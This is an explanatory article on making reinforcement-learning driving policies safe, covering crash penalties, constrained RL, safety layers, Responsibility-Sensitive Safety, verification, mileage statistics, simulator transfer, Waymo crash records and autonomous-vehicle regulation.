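PPO maximises expected return, and a crash only subtracts from it. PPO therefore favours a policy that crashes more often if its extra progress adds more to the return than the extra penalties subtract. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. In a driving version, the return would be progress over a fixed period, before any penalty, and the cost would be the number of crashes in that period.

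| Penalty per crash | Fast policy (12 crashes) | Careful policy (5 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 65 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 |
| 3 | 54 | 55 |

The two policies score the same at a penalty of 20/7, or about 2.86, per crash. At a penalty of 3, the careful policy wins narrowly. But if lighter traffic lets the fast policy earn 100 points instead of 90, it scores 64 and wins again, still with 12 crashes. A limit of 8 crashes would exclude the fast policy however much progress it made.

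Knox and colleagues derive the crash penalty from a target crash rate, but the penalty still doesn't set a limit on the crash rate. Among policies that crash less often than the target, the one with the highest return may still crash more often than others because it drives faster.

### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps crashes out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost:

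maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

The cost might be 1 for each collision, and *d* is the limit. Most methods then combine the two into one number. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with a conventional motion planner, gives the usual form. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, it is

expected return − λ × (expected cost − *d*)

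The Lagrange multiplier λ works like a collision penalty, except that the algorithm adjusts it during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − *d*))

In the example, suppose the limit is 8 crashes, λ starts at 2 and the step size is 0.1. The fast policy scores higher at first, and its 12 crashes raise λ by 0.4 a round, to 2.4, 2.8 and then 3.2. At 3.2 the careful policy scores higher. Its 5 crashes are below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 a round, to 2.9 and then 2.6, where the fast policy scores higher again.

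With only these two policies, λ never settles. The fast policy is in use about three sevenths of the time, which makes the average 8 crashes. The limit holds on average, but the network saved at the end of training may be the one with 12 crashes. A real network can move gradually between driving styles, so the swings are usually smaller. Even so, λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a public road.

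### What the limit assumes

Some of these methods have convergence proofs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one, RCPO, whose proof requires the policy to learn much faster than the multiplier changes. The proof also assumes that the policy never gets stuck at a point where it exceeds the limit and no small change would reduce the violation. Nobody can check this assumption for a large driving network.

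A policy that meets the limit may still be dangerous in particular places, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose that ten trips in every thousand pass a school, and the limit is one crash per thousand trips. A policy that crashes on one in ten of the school trips and on no others meets the limit. One remedy is to make λ depend on the situation, so that the penalty can be raised near the school and left unchanged elsewhere. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method of this kind, Feasible Actor Critic. Another remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, which helps when the cost measures how severe a crash is.

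A strict limit is also hard to enforce because the algorithm has to measure the crash rate. If the limit is one crash per 75,000 km and each batch of training covers 1,000 km, the limit is 0.013 crashes per batch. A batch without a crash lowers the multiplier λ very slightly, while a batch with one crash raises it by 74 times as much, so λ depends mostly on when the last crash happened.

Designers can limit predicted risk instead, which gives the algorithm a training signal in every batch. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving policy against an adversary that disturbs its observations. Two networks estimate the danger of each action, and a constraint keeps the average of the lower estimate below a threshold. However, this limit is only as reliable as the estimates, and using the lower one makes underestimating the danger more likely.

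Several constraints may also be impossible to meet at once. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) tests this with a toy car that learns from an expert controller. The car must keep its acceleration, including braking, under a cap, and it must brake when a pedestrian is visible. If it detects a pedestrian late, it can't brake hard enough without exceeding the cap.

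| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert controller | 18% |
| Learned policy, acceleration cap only | 31% |
| Learned policy, both constraints with equal priority | 14% |
| Learned policy, pedestrian constraint ranked first | 0% |

The policy with only the acceleration cap stayed within the cap but hit more pedestrians than the expert it had copied. A policy can therefore meet a formal limit and still drive unsafely, and a designer who sets several limits has to rank them. The experiment used imitation on a very simple task, so it provides little evidence about crash rates in traffic.

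### Overriding the policy

A safety layer is software that checks each action before it reaches the controls and replaces it if necessary. The framework that described Feasible Actor Critic also gives a common version, which looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose:

minimise ½ × (action − policy's action)², subject to current cost + *g* × action ≤ *d*

A network learns *g*, the change in cost per unit of action. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², the current cost is 0.3, *g* is 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. The layer then reduces the acceleration to (0.5 − 0.3)/0.2 = 1 m/s², the most the limit allows. If the true value of *g* is 0.4, that acceleration brings the cost to 0.7 and breaks the limit, even though the layer solved its equation correctly.

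Other layers use a barrier function *h*, a safety margin that must stay above zero. They let the margin shrink by at most a fixed share at each step. In an exercise from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *h* is 0.5 and the share is 20%, so the next value must be at least 0.4 and the one after that at least 0.32. The margin never reaches zero, provided the car can always brake or steer hard enough to stay within the limit.

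A designer who trains the policy with the layer on has to record the action the car carried out. Otherwise the learning algorithm attributes the good result to the action the policy chose. In the acceleration example, it would learn that accelerating at 2 m/s² is safe, when the car only accelerated at 1 m/s².

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives its limits from physics instead of learning them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

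gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's speed. The rear car has a response time *ρ*, during which it accelerates at *a* in the worst case. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term subtracts the front car's.

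For example, suppose both cars are driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m before it brakes and 16²/8 = 32 m while braking. The front car needs 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 m to stop. The minimum gap is therefore about 25.7 m. When the gap falls below this, the layer overrides the policy and brakes.

If all the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front one. The required gap grows quickly when one of them is wrong.

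| Change in the example | Gap required |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| The front car is really driving at 13 m/s | 29.2 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 38.1 m |
| The front car hits a wall and stops dead | 39.8 m |

RSS relies on perception for both speeds and the gap, so it provides no protection against a vehicle that the sensors miss. The other values are engineering choices. Assuming that cars ahead may brake harder makes the rule safer but lengthens the required gap, and in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into it.

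RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. Its central claim is that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules. If another road user breaks them, a car that follows them may still be in a crash but will not have caused it. For instance, the car cannot control whether another driver runs into it from behind.

The proof about following distance relies entirely on the layer, so it would also hold for an untrained network. A better reward or curriculum can reduce how often the layer intervenes and improve the driving that no rule covers.

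### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. For a privileged planner, the property might be that the network always brakes when a stationary vehicle is between 5 and 10 m ahead and the car is driving at 5 to 8 m/s.

The difficulty of verifying a network can grow exponentially with its size. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Later software can handle much larger networks, but usually only for narrower questions. For example, the annual competition for verification tools has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to given images. The Tartu driving networks have about 600,000 parameters,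 so their size alone does not rule out verification.

The bigger obstacle to proving that a camera policy is safe is defining safety mathematically. Software can try to prove that changing each pixel slightly will not change the steering much. But nobody has a formula for all images that contain a child, so nobody can formally state the requirement that the car brake for all of them. A proof about one decision also does not show what happens over the next hundred, which depends on the road and how other drivers respond.

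### How far a car must drive

Without a proof, the evidence has to come from distance driven. The rule of three gives the simplest case. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below

3 / *n*

Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4, which would require about 215 to 270 million miles without a death.

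A death during the test raises the required distance to 435 million miles at Kalra and Paddock's rate, and a second raises it to 578 million. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% takes data on about 96 deaths, which would mean driving 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as safe as human drivers. Testing for less serious crashes takes far less driving. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, so 1.4 million miles without one would be enough.

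The calculation assumes that the car stays the same. In principle, each software update creates a different driving system, so earlier miles count as evidence only to the extent that the update left behaviour relevant to safety unchanged.

A simulator can cover the required distance in days, but the results are evidence about safety on the road only to the extent that crashes have the same causes in both settings. Suppose a policy crashes once every 10 million km for reasons the simulator models, and once every 100,000 km on the road because it misses pedestrians at dusk, whom the simulator renders too clearly. A billion simulated kilometres would produce about 100 crashes and a precise estimate of one per 10 million km, but the car would crash about 100 times as often on the road. Gigaflow's simulator, for example, leaves out occlusion, so its training provides no evidence about how the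 policy would handle a child hidden behind a van.

### From the simulator to the road

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues showed in *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) that a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator can drive a full-size real car. Their policy used camera images and a second network that labelled the pixels, and only the second network learned from real images. There is less evidence that simulated test results predict road results. Delavari and colleagues still list transfer to the road as a persistent problem in CARLA work.

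In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues measured how well simulation results matched track results. They tested a modular driving system in simulation and repeated selected tests with a real car on a track. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. Simulation was therefore a good way to find dangerous situations. But if one "safe" result in 15 is wrong, simulation is far too unreliable to certify a car that should crash at most once in many thousands of trips.

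Reinforcement learning can worsen the mismatch between simulation and reality, because a policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues found an example with an indoor robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). Robots in their simulator slid along walls after hitting them, and policies learned to use this to get around. The correlation between success in simulation and success in a real room was only 0.18, but it rose to 0.84 after the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, including the sliding. Researchers can therefore measure and improve a simulator's validity, but they need real-world tests to do so.

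### Crash records of driverless fleets

The largest record comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not the distance driven, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

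| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, even with so few crashes. The upper end of the 95% interval is about nine crashes, which would still be 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

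The injury comparison depends partly on a correction for underreporting. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference 74%. The rows for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction.

The gains vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for pedestrians, and 65 and 9 for cyclists. Rear-end crashes showed a smaller percentage reduction, from 169 to 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its cars have limited ways to avoid being hit from behind.

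In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. They found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often.

Teoh and colleagues' main difficulty was that companies had to report far more minor incidents involving automated vehicles than people report when they drive. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of all the incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads by several companies' vehicles, only 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that met it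 over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts that reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90% reduction. The studies count different crashes over different years, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and dense districts generally have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues compare Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area.

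Insurance claims provide a separate check, because they do not depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

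This evidence does not establish how often the cars kill people. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national rate that includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result on deaths and includes them among serious injuries.

For other companies, even the crash rate is unknown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it lacks data on distance driven, so it can compare only the mix of crash types. A company whose crashes are mostly minor could still crash often. A single severe crash can also matter more than the average. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, closed its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

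### Why fleet data cannot grade a reward or curriculum

Waymo's crash record reflects its entire service. The cars have several kinds of sensor, drive only in areas the company has chosen, and can receive advice from a person by radio link. The company also decides when a new software version is ready for the road, and its crash figures combine all versions. Any of these factors could account for part of the result, and Waymo does not publish a comparison that changes only the reward or the order of training.

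Such a comparison would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose a new reward cut the rate of injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 + 0.536) / (0.67 − 0.536)² ≈ 530 million miles

That is nearly twice the distance that all versions combined had driven by June 2026. Developers therefore have to compare rewards and curricula in simulation or on test tracks, where dangerous situations are frequent, and use the fleet's record to check the final system.

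The human average is also a low standard in one respect, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In some simulated tests, Waymo uses the stricter standard of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

### What standards and law require

Two voluntary standards shape how companies argue that a driverless car is safe. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera network mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the known dangers and show that the remaining unknown ones are acceptably rare. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that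 the system is safe enough for a particular use. A reward function or a curriculum can be part of that argument, but good training alone does not satisfy either standard.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach in its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, which its vehicle-standards forum adopted in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, record driving data and monitor their vehicles after release. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs,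 *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

This leaves manufacturers to define what counts as a competent driver. A British proposal for the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have them explain their definition and allow for national differences. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with a list of expected behaviours. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) addresses the validity of simulated evidence by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

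The UN rules come in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. The other is Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the member parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

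In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 already requires manufacturers to show that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. Before approving a vehicle, the authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and the validation of its simulators. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this on the road alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million km at 30 km/h. A 2026 amendment added technical specifications for automated parking.

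In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires a driving test or a safety case before a driverless car goes on the road. The federal standards mostly concern equipment. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop requirements that make sense only for human drivers, including hand and foot brake controls (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). The agency has also asked for comments on its interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles from the standards (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026) and on the UN's global regulation. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating driverless vehicles.
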